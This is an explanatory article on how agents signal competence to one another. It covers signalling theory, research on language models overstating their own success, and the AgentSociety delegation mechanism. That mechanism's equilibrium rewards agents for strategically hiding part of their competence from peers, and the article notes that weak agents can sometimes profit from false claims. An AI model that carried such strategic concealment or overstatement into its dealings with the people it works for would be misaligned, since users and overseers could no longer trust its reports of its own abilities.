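# How agents signal their competence to peers, and why they overstate or hide it

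## What a competence signal is and why agents send one

A competence signal is anything an agent tells another about its own ability to do a task. A job applicant sends one when she describes her skills, and so does a program that attaches "85 per cent confident" to its answer. Such signals matter when someone must choose whom to rely on and cannot observe ability directly. Economists developed the basic theory around 1980, mostly with sellers and workers in mind. The same theory applies to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, now that they pass work to one another.

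In a hypothetical example, three software agents, A, B and C, repair faulty database queries. A succeeds 90 times in 100, B 60 times and C 30 times. Each agent knows its own success rate but not the others'. C receives a faulty query, which it can try to repair itself or hand to A or B.

An agent's competence is the probability that it succeeds at a given kind of task. Agent A, for example, has a competence of 0.9 at query repair but might have only 0.1 at translation. When A reports its competence at query repair to agent C, it sends a competence signal. A overstates if it reports 0.95 and understates if it reports 0.5. C, the receiver, hears the signal and decides whether to delegate to A, which means handing over a task, a vote or a decision. An agent's influence is the amount of delegation it attracts. C may also repeat A's figure to a neighbour in the network, which may repeat it to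 its own neighbours. This spread of signals is called diffusion.

A fee for doing the repair is enough reason for an agent to report a high success rate. But an agent may also hide its competence to avoid exposure, which is the loss it suffers because others have learned its true competence. Suppose the owner of the three agents learns that A succeeds nine times in ten, and from then on sends A all the hardest queries at the old fee. A then fails more often and earns less than it did before the owner knew.

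An agent's most profitable action depends on what the others do. Economists call that action a best response, and they call a set of strategies an equilibrium if each is a best response to the others. Suppose the fee goes to whoever gets the task, whether or not the repair works. A claim of 1.0 then carries no penalty and might help, so A and B both make it. C learns nothing from two identical claims and picks between them by tossing a coin. No agent can gain by changing its strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium, but a poor one because the weaker agent gets the job half the time. Suppose instead that a working repair earns 1 and a failed one loses 2. A gains 0.7 on average by taking the job, while B loses 0.2 and does better to admit that it is not up to the work. Rules that make honest reporting a best response are called incentive compatible.

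Unlike the agents in the scene, real AI agents do not know their own success rates. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested was overconfident about its own success, though most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model that had just finished its tasks estimated its success rate at 77 per cent, when the true rate was 22. *Blind Spots* (2026) found that newer models still have the problem. It compared models' forecasts, made before they started work, with their results on two sets of command-line tasks, and the gap ranged from 13 percentage points for the best-calibrated model on the easier set to 41 for the worst on the harder one. An agent may therefore overstate its competence sincerely, and a receiver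 who notices cannot tell from the number alone whether the sender had a motive.

### How a receiver changes its mind

If C can observe some of an agent's results, it doesn't have to rely on anyone's claims. An agent's reputation is what receivers currently believe about it, given its record. The standard account of how a reputation should change is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior belief in a hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, then divides by the overall probability of the evidence.

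Suppose able agents succeed with probability 0.8 and weak ones with probability 0.4, and C thinks a newcomer is able with probability 0.5. If the newcomer succeeds, C's belief that it is able rises to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 0.67. If it then fails, which an able agent does with probability 0.2 and a weak one with probability 0.6, the belief falls to (0.67 × 0.2) / (0.67 × 0.2 + 0.33 × 0.6), or 0.4. C now thinks the newcomer is less likely to be able than when it had no record. The success doubled the odds that it was able, but the failure cut them to a third, because able agents succeed twice as often as weak ones while weak agents fail three times as often as able ones.

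*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) uses these ratios to give a general definition of good news. An observation is good news about ability if more able agents are always more likely to produce it. Such an observation raises the receiver's estimate of ability, whatever the receiver believed before. The definition applies to statements as well as results. If able and weak agents are equally likely to announce "I am able", the ratio is one and the receiver's estimate stays at 0.5.

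### Claims that nobody can check

Economists call a message cheap talk when it takes no money or effort to send, doesn't bind the sender and can't be verified. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a worker, Sally, who tells the Rayco Corporation how able she is. Rayco has a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill, and initially thinks she is equally likely to have high or low ability. In the paper's first example, the undemanding job would bore Sally if her ability is high, and the demanding one would overwhelm her if it is low. She therefore has no reason to lie and Rayco has no reason to doubt her, so Rayco can choose the right job for her based on what she says.

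In the next example, Sally wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better. An able Sally and a less able one therefore say the same thing, and Rayco learns nothing. On Farrell and Rabin's payoffs, Rayco then does best to give her the undemanding job, which is worth 1.5 to it on average, compared with 0.5 for the demanding one. This hurts the able Sally, who gets a payoff of 0 instead of the 2 she would have had in the demanding job, only because a less able Sally would have used the same words.

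*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses the case between these extremes, where the two sides' interests partly conflict. In the usual worked example, the sender's competence t lies anywhere from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. The receiver wants to set an action, such as a workload with pay to match, at exactly t. The sender wants it set at t + b, where b, the bias, measures how far their interests diverge. Both know b. In equilibrium, an exact figure cannot be credible. If the receiver believed it, the sender would add b, and if the receiver subtracted b, the sender would add 2b. A message that only places t within an interval can be credible, because the sender can then exaggerate only by claiming a higher interval. For most senders even the next interval up is too high, since it would bring them work they cannot handle.

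The interval lengths follow from the condition that a sender whose competence is exactly on the border between two intervals must find both messages equally good. The receiver acts on the midpoint of the interval it hears. If the lower interval has length L and the upper one has length M, the border sender's ideal action, t + b, is L/2 + b above the lower midpoint and M/2 − b below the upper one. Setting these distances equal gives M = L + 4b, so each interval is 4b longer than the one below it.

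With b = 0.12 there is room for only two intervals, from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1. A bias of 0.04 allows four and a bias of 0.01 allows seven. Once b reaches 0.25 a single interval covers everything and the talk is empty. High claims are also vaguer than low ones, which makes sense: from someone who would like to look better than he is, an admission of weakness is the more believable statement. (Crawford and Sobel's original proof that such equilibria exist contained some errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*. The theorem itself was right.)

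However well interests align, there is always another equilibrium in which talk achieves nothing. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of his MIT course, uses the standard name, a babbling equilibrium. The receiver ignores every message, so the sender has no reason to make messages informative, and the receiver loses nothing by ignoring uninformative messages. Farrell and Rabin find this absurd for people who share a language and have no conflict of interest. They argue that listeners start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

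In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play the sender in this game. Left to themselves, the models announced the true value plus their bias instead of the vague intervals the theory predicts. At b = 0.01, 99.5 per cent of reports fell within 0.002 of that sum. A receiver who knows this can subtract b to recover the true value. On a scale where 1 is full revelation, the models averaged between 0.82 and 0.96 across the positive biases, excluding one model that broke the format too often, while the most informative equilibrium lies between 0.18 and 0.53. These scores don't show that the models were honest, because the receiver was a statistical routine fitted to the messages, and against such a receiver vagueness would have served the sender worse than transparent exaggeration. Crawford and Sobel's intervals describe two parties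 who each respond to the other, and the experiment had only one such party.

### Evidence that anyone can check

Now suppose every agent keeps a log of past repairs that C can replay, and that the agent can withhold but not alter. Grossman (1981) showed in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* that hiding the truth fails under such conditions, and Milgrom gave a version of the same argument.

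Suppose C knows that an agent's competence is 0.9, 0.6 or 0.3, each equally likely, and pays a fee equal to its best estimate.

| Agents that stay silent | C's estimate of a silent agent | Who gains by showing the log |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.60 | The 0.9 agent, which gets 0.9 instead of 0.6 |
| 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.45 | The 0.6 agent, which gets 0.6 instead of 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | Nobody; the 0.3 agent gets 0.3 either way |

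If all three kept silent, the best would disclose its competence. That would lower the estimate of those still silent, so the middle one would disclose too, and after that silence could only mean 0.3. Economists call this unravelling. The rows are steps in reasoning and need not happen one after another. C can work through them on first meeting a stranger, and Grossman stresses that his buyers have no experience of the seller. The same reasoning applies to partial disclosure. In Grossman's example, a seller who states that a box holds "at least six apples" reveals that it holds only six, because with seven he would have claimed seven.

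The argument holds only if C knows that the log exists. Milgrom states that his buyer can detect when the seller is holding something back. If some agents never kept a log, an agent that shows none may not be hiding anything, and C can no longer assume the worst.

The cost of showing the log must also be low enough. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), a cost prevents unravelling only if it is so large that some agents would end up worse off by disclosing than by passing for the worst type. In the example, a cost of 0.4 is large enough, because the middle agent would net 0.2 by showing its log and gets 0.3 by keeping quiet. A cost of 0.2 allows two equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what C expects. If C takes silence to mean 0.3, the middle agent discloses and nets 0.4. If C takes silence to mean 0.45, the middle agent stays quiet, and C's estimate is again correct.

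Real receivers are also not always sceptical of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran the game in a laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. Senders showed good results and withheld bad ones, and without repeated feedback, many receivers thought too well of those who stayed silent. A weak agent benefits from saying nothing to such receivers.

When nobody can check competence but everybody can see the result, Grossman suggests that a guarantee can substitute for proof. A lawyer cannot easily prove her skill, but she can agree to a small fee if she loses and a large one if she wins. The fine of 2 for a failed repair works similarly for A and B. Most real signals fall somewhere between a boast that carries no penalty if false and a log that others can replay, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and checkable disclosure as two ends of a continuum.

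### Two opposite temptations

An agent is tempted to overstate its competence when it gains from influence. B, for example, wants the fee and may get it by giving a higher number. An agent is tempted to understate its competence when it would lose more from others knowing what it can do than it would gain from influence. Farrell and Rabin have another game that illustrates this. Sally knows which of two jobs needs doing. If she tells Rayco before it hires her, Rayco assigns her that job and her payoff is 2. If she doesn't, Rayco's best move is to hire her as a manager who chooses the job, and her payoff is 3. Her silence reduces Rayco's payoff from 5 to 3. Sally hides knowledge rather than ability, but the same motive applies to any agent whose terms get worse once others know what it can do.

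Understating ability is much harder to expose than overstating it, because an agent can fail a test on purpose but can't pass one just by wanting to. A log of successes is therefore good evidence of ability, while a log of failures is weak evidence of inability. This makes it hard for unravelling to run in reverse. If looking able brought only harder work, the weakest agent would hurry to prove its weakness, and C would take silence as a sign of strength, but the weakest agent's failures would not be convincing proof.

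Which temptation wins, and whether receivers see through it, depends on the answers to four questions.

1. What does the agent earn its reward for? A fee for every task it attracts favours overstating. A reward that shrinks as others learn its ability favours holding back, and in AgentSociety, a system of AI agents on a network, the payment rule rewards telling neighbours only part of one's ability.
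2. Does a claim bind the agent? A guarantee, a fine or a log that it cannot alter makes a false claim expensive or impossible. Without any of these the claim is cheap talk, and its worth depends on how closely interests align.
3. Who sees the outcome? If only C learns that B's repair failed, B can make the same boast to the next receiver. If the news spreads, B pays for the boast with every later client.
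4. How do receivers update? A Bayesian receiver discounts a claim that everyone would make and suspects a silence that only the weak would keep, while a credulous one does neither. The task is harder when one record has to inform beliefs about two unknown traits, as it does in The Confidence Game, a model of an AI agent that earns a payment each time somebody relies on it.

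## AgentSociety: how its payment rule rewards telling neighbours only part of one's ability

AgentSociety is a set of rules by which AI agents with different owners can pass user requests to one another without a central dispatcher. Kesari and Kesari proposed the rules in *AgentSociety* (May 2026). (An unrelated simulator of city life has the same name.) Under these rules, an agent earns most when it tells a neighbour only enough about its competence to win that neighbour's vote. Kesari and Kesari intend this, and call the strategy "minimally sufficient information disclosure".

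The rules combine two older ideas, using liquid democracy to determine who does the work and an unusual kind of auction, the diffusion auction, to determine payment.

### Votes that can be passed on

In liquid democracy, a participant can vote directly or delegate the vote to someone else, who can cast it or pass it on along with every other vote they hold. If Maria delegates to Tom and Tom delegates to Ines, Ines casts three votes. This ability to pass votes on is usually called transitivity (Brill, Colley and colleagues, 2026, *Cycles in Liquid Democracy*). Simpler forms of proxy voting allow only one step. The person at the end of a chain, who doesn't delegate further, is often called a guru.

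*Modeling Liquid Democracy* (Grossi, Nitsche and Papasotiropoulos, 2026) traces vote delegation back to Lewis Carroll, who proposed in 1884 that election candidates could transfer the votes they had received. In Bryan Ford's 2002 model, voters chose their own delegates, who could pass the votes on again. People may delegate to someone who shares their preferences or to someone who knows more about the question. In AgentSociety only ability counts, and agents pass their votes towards whoever seems best at the task.

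### Paying buyers to invite their rivals

Li, Hao and colleagues (2017) introduced the diffusion auction in *Mechanism Design in Social Networks*. A seller has one item and knows only a few buyers, but wants bids from everyone who can be reached through their contacts, direct or indirect. In an ordinary auction, buyers have no reason to spread the news, because inviting a rival may make them lose the item or pay more for it.

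Suppose the seller knows Ann, who values the item at 5, and Ben, who values it at 4. Ann also knows Carol, who values it at 10, and Dev, who values it at 8. The seller runs a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If Ann doesn't tell her friends about the auction, she wins, pays 4 and gains 1. If she invites them, Carol wins and Ann gains nothing.

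Li and colleagues' information diffusion mechanism pays Ann for the difference she makes. Carol wins and pays 8, the highest bid without her. If Ann had stayed away, Carol and Dev would never have heard of the sale, and the highest bid would have been 4. Ann therefore receives 8 − 4 = 4, and the seller keeps the other 4. Ann gains 4 by inviting her friends and only 1 by keeping quiet, while the seller is no worse off than before.

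Sellers can do much better than that. *Selling Multiple Items via Social Networks* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2019) gives a larger example in which the winner pays 17, a buyer who passed the news on gets 1, and the seller keeps 16. She could have got at most 7 from her own neighbours.

Li and colleagues pay each inviter only the increase that he or she adds to the price, so the rewards along a chain can never exceed what the winner pays. They first tried an older rule, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which pays each person the whole gain that depends on them. Under that rule, the seller can lose money. Suppose there are four buyers in a line, and only the last wants the item, which she values at 1. The sale depends on each of the three buyers between her and the seller, so each of them receives 1. The winner pays nothing, so the seller loses 3.

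The rule doesn't always give the item to the person who values it most. Without Dev, Ann's 5 would be the highest bid apart from Carol's, and the mechanism would leave the item with Ann, although Carol values it twice as much. *Probabilistic Mechanism Design in Diffusion Auctions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that no diffusion auction can always give the item to the person who values it most, never cost the seller money, and also make honest bids and full invitations a best response. The paper proposes a lottery that reduces the value lost this way. On a line of four buyers with values of 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, the 2017 rule gives the item to the first buyer. The lottery raises the winner's expected value from 0.2 to 0.72.

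The 2017 rule does achieve honesty, because a buyer can do no better than to bid her true value and invite everyone she knows, whatever the others do. Ann's reward depends on two bids by other people, 4 and 8. She could change the outcome only by bidding above 8 and winning the item. She would then pay 4 for something worth 5 to her and gain 1 instead of 4.

AgentSociety also bases an agent's payment on the difference between two figures. But one of those figures depends on what the agent has told its neighbour, so the payment no longer makes full disclosure a best response.

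### From a request to a winning path

In AgentSociety, agents that can do the same kind of task form a community, though some do it better than others. Each agent's competence is private. Some pairs of agents are linked as neighbours, and all an agent knows about its neighbours' competence is what they have told it. Each user request goes to every agent. For a request with a single task, a round has six steps.

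1. Each agent that can do the task compares its own competence with the signals it has received. It then keeps its vote or delegates it to a neighbour in the same community.
2. It sends this choice to a ledger, a neutral record-keeper whose rules all agents know, and reports a competence along with it.
3. The ledger follows the delegations and counts the votes. The guru with the most votes gets the task, and the delegations that lead to it form the winning path.
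4. For each agent on the winning path, the ledger recounts the votes as if that agent had kept its own. If the agent would then have won, it is critical.
5. The ledger pays the critical agents. Everyone else gets nothing.
6. Each agent sees its own payment and decides what to tell each neighbour before the next request.

An agent therefore reports its competence to the ledger and also signals it to neighbours. The payment formula uses the report but not the signals, which serve only to attract votes in later rounds. An agent can signal different things to different neighbours, and can attach a private message. Because neighbours log what they hear, silence in a later round counts as repeating the last figure, so an agent can't retract a figure by going silent.

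The fourth step tests whether an agent's delegation mattered. Suppose ten agents delegate directly to the same guru, and no other guru has more than one vote. If any one of the ten had kept its vote, the guru would still have won by a wide margin, so none is critical and none earns anything. An agent becomes critical by gathering other agents' votes before it delegates, because it could then have won the task by keeping those votes. Kesari and Kesari argue that the critical agents for a task always form an unbroken chain, each delegating to the next, with the guru at the end.

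When a request has several tasks, its path has to cross from one community to another. Among the agents whose votes a guru holds, the ledger picks the one that reports the highest total competence on the remaining tasks. If that agent has a link into the next community, the path follows it to the guru that the agent's contact there voted for. The ledger adds up the votes along each complete path and gives the whole request to the path with the most votes. An agent that declares a link that doesn't work pays a penalty.

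Kesari and Kesari give the example of a flight booking. The first winning path delivers a booking with 2 per cent in rewards, although two agents outside the path could have helped to deliver a better one. Those two earned nothing, so they now have a reason to tell their neighbours more about what they can do. When a similar request arrives, the votes shift and the user gets a booking with 5 per cent in rewards.

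### What a critical agent earns

Number the critical agents for a task from 1 up to the guru, in the order in which the votes flow. Write c′ᵢ for the competence that agent i reports to the ledger. Agent i then receives

f(c′ᵢ) − f(c′ᵢ₋₁)

where f is a function that turns competence into money and rises with it. For the first critical agent the previous report counts as zero. The guru also receives a base fee for the cost of doing the work.

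The ledger multiplies each difference by a factor. The factor is +1 as long as the next agent in the chain is at least as competent as agent i has reported, and a large negative number otherwise, which makes it very expensive to delegate to a weaker agent. (The paper's main formula prints the signs the other way round. The version here comes from the instructions that Kesari and Kesari wrote for language models, and it is the one that agrees with the total they give for the user's bill.)

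If all the factors are +1, most of the terms cancel when the payments are added up. With three critical agents, for example, the payments are f(c′₁), f(c′₂) − f(c′₁) and f(c′₃) − f(c′₂), which total f(c′₃). The user therefore pays for the competence of the agent that does the work, plus the base fee, however many intermediaries share the money.

An agent that keeps its vote may report only its own competence. If it delegates, it may report more, up to the figure its chosen neighbour has told it, provided the neighbour can actually perform at that level. A weak agent can therefore earn money by delegating to a strong neighbour.

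The more the strong agent tells the weak agent, the more the weak agent may report, and the ledger subtracts that report from the strong agent's payment.

### Three agents in a line

One of the paper's test networks is a line of three agents with competences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5. The two stronger agents are at the ends and have no link to each other, and each wants the middle agent's vote. We can keep the arithmetic simple by setting f(x) = x and ignoring the base fee.

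Suppose the 0.5 agent has told the middle agent the truth, 0.50, and the 0.6 agent has told it 0.51. The middle agent delegates to the 0.6 agent and reports 0.51 to both the ledger and the 0.5 agent. Since 0.51 is higher than 0.50, the 0.5 agent delegates to the middle agent, and all three votes end up with the 0.6 agent.

The ledger then checks whether each agent is critical, meaning that it would have won if it had kept its vote. The 0.5 agent would have lost by two votes to one, so it isn't critical and receives nothing. The middle agent would have won by two votes to one, with its own vote and the 0.5 agent's, so it is critical and receives 0.51 − 0 = 0.51. The 0.6 agent did keep its vote and won, so it is also critical and receives 0.60 − 0.51 = 0.09.

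The middle agent gets a larger share than the agent that does the work because both its neighbours want its vote, and competition between them has led them to offer it more. The signal works as a bid for that vote, and Kesari and Kesari use the term "influence bids".

The next table shows what the 0.6 agent earns from other signals, if the 0.5 agent sticks to 0.50.

| The 0.6 agent's signal | Who gets the middle agent's vote | Highest report open to the middle agent | What the 0.6 agent earns |
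|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | The 0.5 agent | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.51 | The 0.6 agent | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| 0.55 | The 0.6 agent | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | The 0.6 agent | 0.60 | 0 |

The agent with ability 0.6 loses the vote to a weaker rival if it reports only 0.45. If it reports the full 0.60, it wins the vote but gives away the whole reward. In the paper's simulated network of 14 agents, the reward an agent keeps also rises and then falls as it reveals more of its ability.

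In general, an agent does best by sending the lowest signal that still beats the receiver's best alternative. Suppose the agent has competence c and sends the signal s. Let r be that alternative, which is the larger of the receiver's own competence and the highest signal from anyone else. If s is below r, the agent loses the vote and earns nothing. If s is above r and the receiver turns out to be critical, the agent earns f(c) − f(s), which falls as s rises. For example, if there were no 0.5 agent on the line, the 0.6 agent would only have to beat the middle agent's own 0.3, so it could signal 0.31 and keep 0.29.

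An agent doesn't know r in advance, because it can't see what its rivals are telling the receiver. Kesari and Kesari therefore have it start low and say more only after failing to attract a vote. On the line, the 0.6 agent might open with 0.31. The 0.5 agent, now without the vote, answers with 0.32, and the two keep raising their signals like bidders calling out prices at an auction. The 0.5 agent reaches 0.50, the 0.6 agent goes to 0.51, and the bidding stops there, because the 0.5 agent would lose 0.02 (0.50 − 0.52) if it won the vote with a signal of 0.52. This counts a tie in the ledger's test as a win for the middle agent.

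The rules also discourage overstating. If the 0.6 agent signals 0.65 and the middle agent reports that figure, the 0.6 agent loses 0.05. The middle agent has then reported more than the next agent in the chain can deliver, which triggers the large negative factor. Kesari and Kesari set this factor at 100 in their tests with language models, so the middle agent would lose 100 × 0.65 = 65. Strangely, the agent that believed the false signal loses over a thousand times as much as the agent that sent it.

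Still, as long as senders avoid losses, a receiver can treat every signal about the sender's own work as a minimum. An agent that says 0.51 has a competence of at least 0.51. Grossman's buyers could take "at least six apples" to mean exactly six, but the middle agent can't infer an exact competence in this way. A 0.6 agent and a 0.9 agent facing the same rival would both say 0.51, because that is enough to compete and neither gains anything by saying more.

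### The equilibrium

Kesari and Kesari describe an equilibrium in which every agent follows three rules, one each for its vote, its report and its signals. Agent i's true competence is cᵢ, its report to the ledger is c′ᵢ, and the signal that neighbour j has sent it is cⱼ→ᵢ. The highest signal it has received from any neighbour is dᵢ.

| Decision | Rule in symbols | On the three-agent line |
|---|---|---|
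| Vote | Keep it if cᵢ ≥ dᵢ; otherwise delegate to the neighbour j with the highest cⱼ→ᵢ | The 0.6 agent keeps its vote; the middle agent delegates to the 0.6 agent |
| Report | c′ᵢ = cᵢ if i keeps its vote; c′ᵢ = ĉᵢ if it delegates | The 0.6 agent reports 0.6; the middle agent reports 0.5 |
| Signal from j to i | cⱼ→ᵢ = c′ᵢ if c′ⱼ > c′ᵢ; otherwise c′ⱼ | The 0.6 agent tells the middle agent 0.5 |

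Under the voting rule, an agent delegates to the neighbour with the highest signal if that signal is higher than its own competence. If the middle agent kept its vote, it could report only 0.3, but by delegating it can report what the 0.6 agent has told it. An agent that isn't critical earns nothing whichever way it votes, so delegating to a more competent neighbour may not help it but doesn't hurt it.

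Under the reporting rule, gurus report their true competence to the ledger, because a guru's payment rises with its own report and reporting less would lower it. The 0.6 agent therefore reports 0.6 to the ledger while telling its neighbour 0.5. An agent that delegates reports ĉᵢ, which stands for the competence of the best alternative to the agent that will do the work. On the line, that alternative is the 0.5 agent.

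In the proof's wording, ĉᵢ is the competence of the best agent within reach that is not on the path between the receiver and the sender. The theorem's formula doesn't quite match that wording. Applied literally to the line, it includes only the 0.6 agent and the middle agent, and gives 0.3. A signal of 0.3 would lose the middle agent's vote to the 0.5 agent, so the proof's wording must be the intended definition.

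Under the signalling rule, an agent in effect sends the lower of two reports, its own and the receiver's. A strong agent matches what the receiver can already report and does not reveal the rest of its ability. The theorem leaves out the small margin that breaks the tie between 0.5 and 0.5, so the table has 0.5 where the worked example had 0.51. As the margin shrinks, the 0.6 agent's payment approaches 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. This is how much more competent it is than the agent that would otherwise have done the job, which is what Kesari and Kesari mean when they say that agents earn their marginal contribution.

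An agent's pay can depend on a rival it has no direct contact with, because information about competence passes along the links. Another of the paper's test networks is a line of seven agents whose competences begin 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.65. The 0.7 agent, at the end of the line, is linked only to the 0.5 agent. But the 0.65 agent, three links away, can tell the 0.4 agent what it can do, and the 0.4 agent can pass this on to the 0.5 agent. If each of these three signals as high a competence as it can without making a loss, the 0.7 agent has to signal slightly more than 0.65 and keeps only about 0.05.

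Intermediaries follow the same rule when they pass a signal on. In their instructions to language models, Kesari and Kesari give the example of an agent with a competence of 0.2 that has heard 0.439 from one neighbour, to which it has delegated, and 0.419 from another. They recommend telling the second neighbour 0.425, which is enough to win its vote but less than the 0.439 the agent heard. If the second neighbour then reports 0.425 and turns out to be critical, the intermediary keeps 0.439 − 0.425 = 0.014.

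This intermediary claims more than twice its own competence, which is overstating by the usual definition. The rules allow this because the task will go to an agent that can do it. The same payment formula leads experts to understate their competence and intermediaries to overstate theirs. An intermediary also gains nothing by signalling back to the neighbour whose claim it relies on, since that neighbour has already claimed at least as much.

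### What a neighbour can do with a good guess

An agent can't easily hide its competence for long from a neighbour that can watch its results. Suppose the 0.6 agent has told the middle agent that its ability is 0.51, but the middle agent has seen it succeed in about 60 tasks out of 100. The middle agent would now gain by reporting 0.59 to the ledger, because its own payment would rise from 0.51 to 0.59, while the 0.6 agent's would fall from 0.09 to 0.01. The penalty for delegating to a weaker agent wouldn't apply, since the 0.6 agent can deliver 0.59.

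A separate rule prevents this. An agent may report more than its own competence only if the neighbour it delegates to can deliver that much and has also claimed that much. The middle agent's own competence is 0.3 and the highest claim it has heard is 0.51, so it may report at most 0.51. The ledger penalises any higher report as misreporting, even if the guess is exactly right. Kesari and Kesari hold that the ledger can verify this from the reports it receives.

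Because of this cap, the 0.6 agent can keep its share even when its neighbours see it succeed. Without the cap, understating would protect it only until they worked out the truth. Kesari and Kesari describe each agent as choosing between influence and exposure, and they explain exposure in terms of beliefs, saying that a neighbour that knows an agent's true competence will reduce its future payments. Under their own rules, though, only a higher signal raises the neighbour's permitted report, even if the neighbour's belief is correct.

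A guess might still be useful in bargaining. The middle agent could switch its vote from the 0.6 agent to the 0.5 agent, whose offer is only 0.01 lower. Kesari and Kesari advise an agent that fails to attract a vote to raise its signal. A 0.6 agent that followed this advice would go to 0.52, then 0.53, and each step would raise the middle agent's permitted report. A middle agent that had guessed 0.6 would know roughly how long to hold out. The equilibrium doesn't rule this out, because it only compares what agents earn within a single round, where the middle agent does best by taking the higher offer.

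## AgentSociety: what its proofs, simulations and language-model tests show

Kesari and Kesari tested AgentSociety in simulations, with language models and on standard benchmarks. Most of the agents followed a preprogrammed strategy. The results show that the rules send work to able agents when all agents behave as intended. The results are much weaker evidence that self-interested agents would behave that way. In some networks, a weak agent can profit from a false claim.

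### How one agent's pay changes with its signal

Kesari and Kesari varied the signal of one agent in the 14-agent network mentioned earlier. That agent has a competence of 0.9, and its two neighbours have competences of 0.5 and 0.7.

| Signal | Votes | Wins the task? | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 0 | No | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | No | 0 |
| 0.6 | 2 | No | 0 |
| 0.7 | 4 | Yes | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | Yes | 0.1 |

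The agent's payoff is zero unless it gets enough votes to win, in which case it is 0.9 minus the agent's signal. Raising the signal from 0.7 to 0.8 more than doubles the agent's votes but halves its payoff, from 0.2 to 0.1, because a signal of 0.7 already gets enough votes to win.

The links in the network explain the jumps in votes. When the 0.9 agent signals 0.6, it wins its weaker neighbour's vote, and at 0.7 it also wins the votes of two agents behind that neighbour. At 0.8 it adds its stronger neighbour and the four agents behind that one. If the stronger neighbour already had those four votes, it would have five with its own and would beat the four that the 0.9 agent gets at 0.7. The 0.9 agent would then have to signal slightly more than 0.7 to win. Kesari and Kesari don't report what the other agents were signalling, so the 0.9 agent's best signal may be a little higher than the table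 suggests.

### Seventeen programmed agents

Kesari and Kesari also ran 50 rounds on each of 100 random networks of 17 agents. They set each agent's competence to z/(1 + z), where z was drawn from a log-normal distribution. Half of the agents therefore have a competence below about 0.27 and only one in six has a competence above 0.5, so a network has few experts to find.

Over the 50 rounds, the average competence of the agents that won the tasks rose towards the highest in the network, and payments to intermediaries rose too. The climb was gradual partly because the setup let an agent raise its report to the ledger by only 0.02 per round, so going from 0.3 to 0.6 would take 15 rounds.

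Every agent in these runs followed the same programmed rule, which raises signals in small fixed steps. No agent could lie or look for a better strategy. The simulations therefore show what happens when every agent follows the rule, but not whether any agent would want to depart from it.

### Six language models among programmed agents

Kesari and Kesari replaced one programmed agent with a language model to see how less predictable agents would behave. They tested six models this way, on networks of three to seven agents. In each round, the model first chose where its vote should go and what to report to the ledger, and then what to tell each neighbour. It could see its own earlier choices and payments. The table compares the models' decisions with those of the programmed rule.

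| Model | Delegation choices that matched the rule | Average error in reports | Average error in signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 45.67% | 0.067 | 0.071 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.67% | 0.069 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.00% | 0.043 | 0.057 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.33% | 0.037 | 0.040 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.33% | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| GPT-5 mini | 81.00% | 0.033 | 0.041 |

The three weakest models did only moderately better than chance. The paper lists three networks, in which the model had three, five and three options for its vote, so random choices would have matched the rule about 29 per cent of the time if the networks counted equally. These three models also earned no payments. Llama tended to keep its vote when it should have delegated.

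The other three delegated sensibly but disclosed too much in some of the networks. Their average signalling error of about 0.04 is large enough to matter, because on the three-agent line a difference of 0.01 decides who gets the middle agent's vote, and the strongest agent's whole reward is 0.09.

The language models' instructions explained that a rational agent starts with low signals and raises them only as far as necessary, and that signalling too much reduces its share. The experiment therefore tested whether models could carry out a strategy they had been given, not whether they would discover it themselves. Even with this advice, some models disclosed too much.

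The language model was not the most competent agent in any of the three listed networks. Its competence was 0.3 in the first and 0.4 in the second, where it mainly had to act as an intermediary. In the third it was 0.65, but another agent had 0.7. The results therefore provide little evidence about the case that matters most for understating, in which the most competent agent has to decide how much of its ability to hide.

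All six models date from 2024 or 2025 and are well behind the best current ones. The newer models in the table came closer to the programmed rule, but several were also larger, so the trend is only a rough guide to what today's models would do.

### Gains from sending each question to the right model

Kesari and Kesari then used AgentSociety to divide real test questions among models. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, and from 15 tests of reasoning, mathematics and following instructions on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They also used tasks from SWE-bench, in which models must fix real faults in software from five open-source projects.

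Each network had six models as agents. Kesari and Kesari estimated each model's competence in each subject from a training portion of the questions, then scored the network on the rest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Best possible routing" means sending each subject's questions to the model best at that subject.

| Test | Best single model | AgentSociety | Best possible routing |
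|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 75.68 | 77.54 | 78.21 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 57.14 | 65.47 | 65.65 |
| SWE-bench, stronger models | 70.24 | 73.41 | 73.81 |
| SWE-bench, weaker models | 50.79 | 56.35 | 58.73 |

The gains come from differences between the models. On the MMLU-Pro training questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 86 per cent in mathematics and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 75 per cent. In law, Claude scored 66 per cent and Gemini 57 per cent. A network that sends mathematics questions to Gemini and law questions to Claude beats either model alone.

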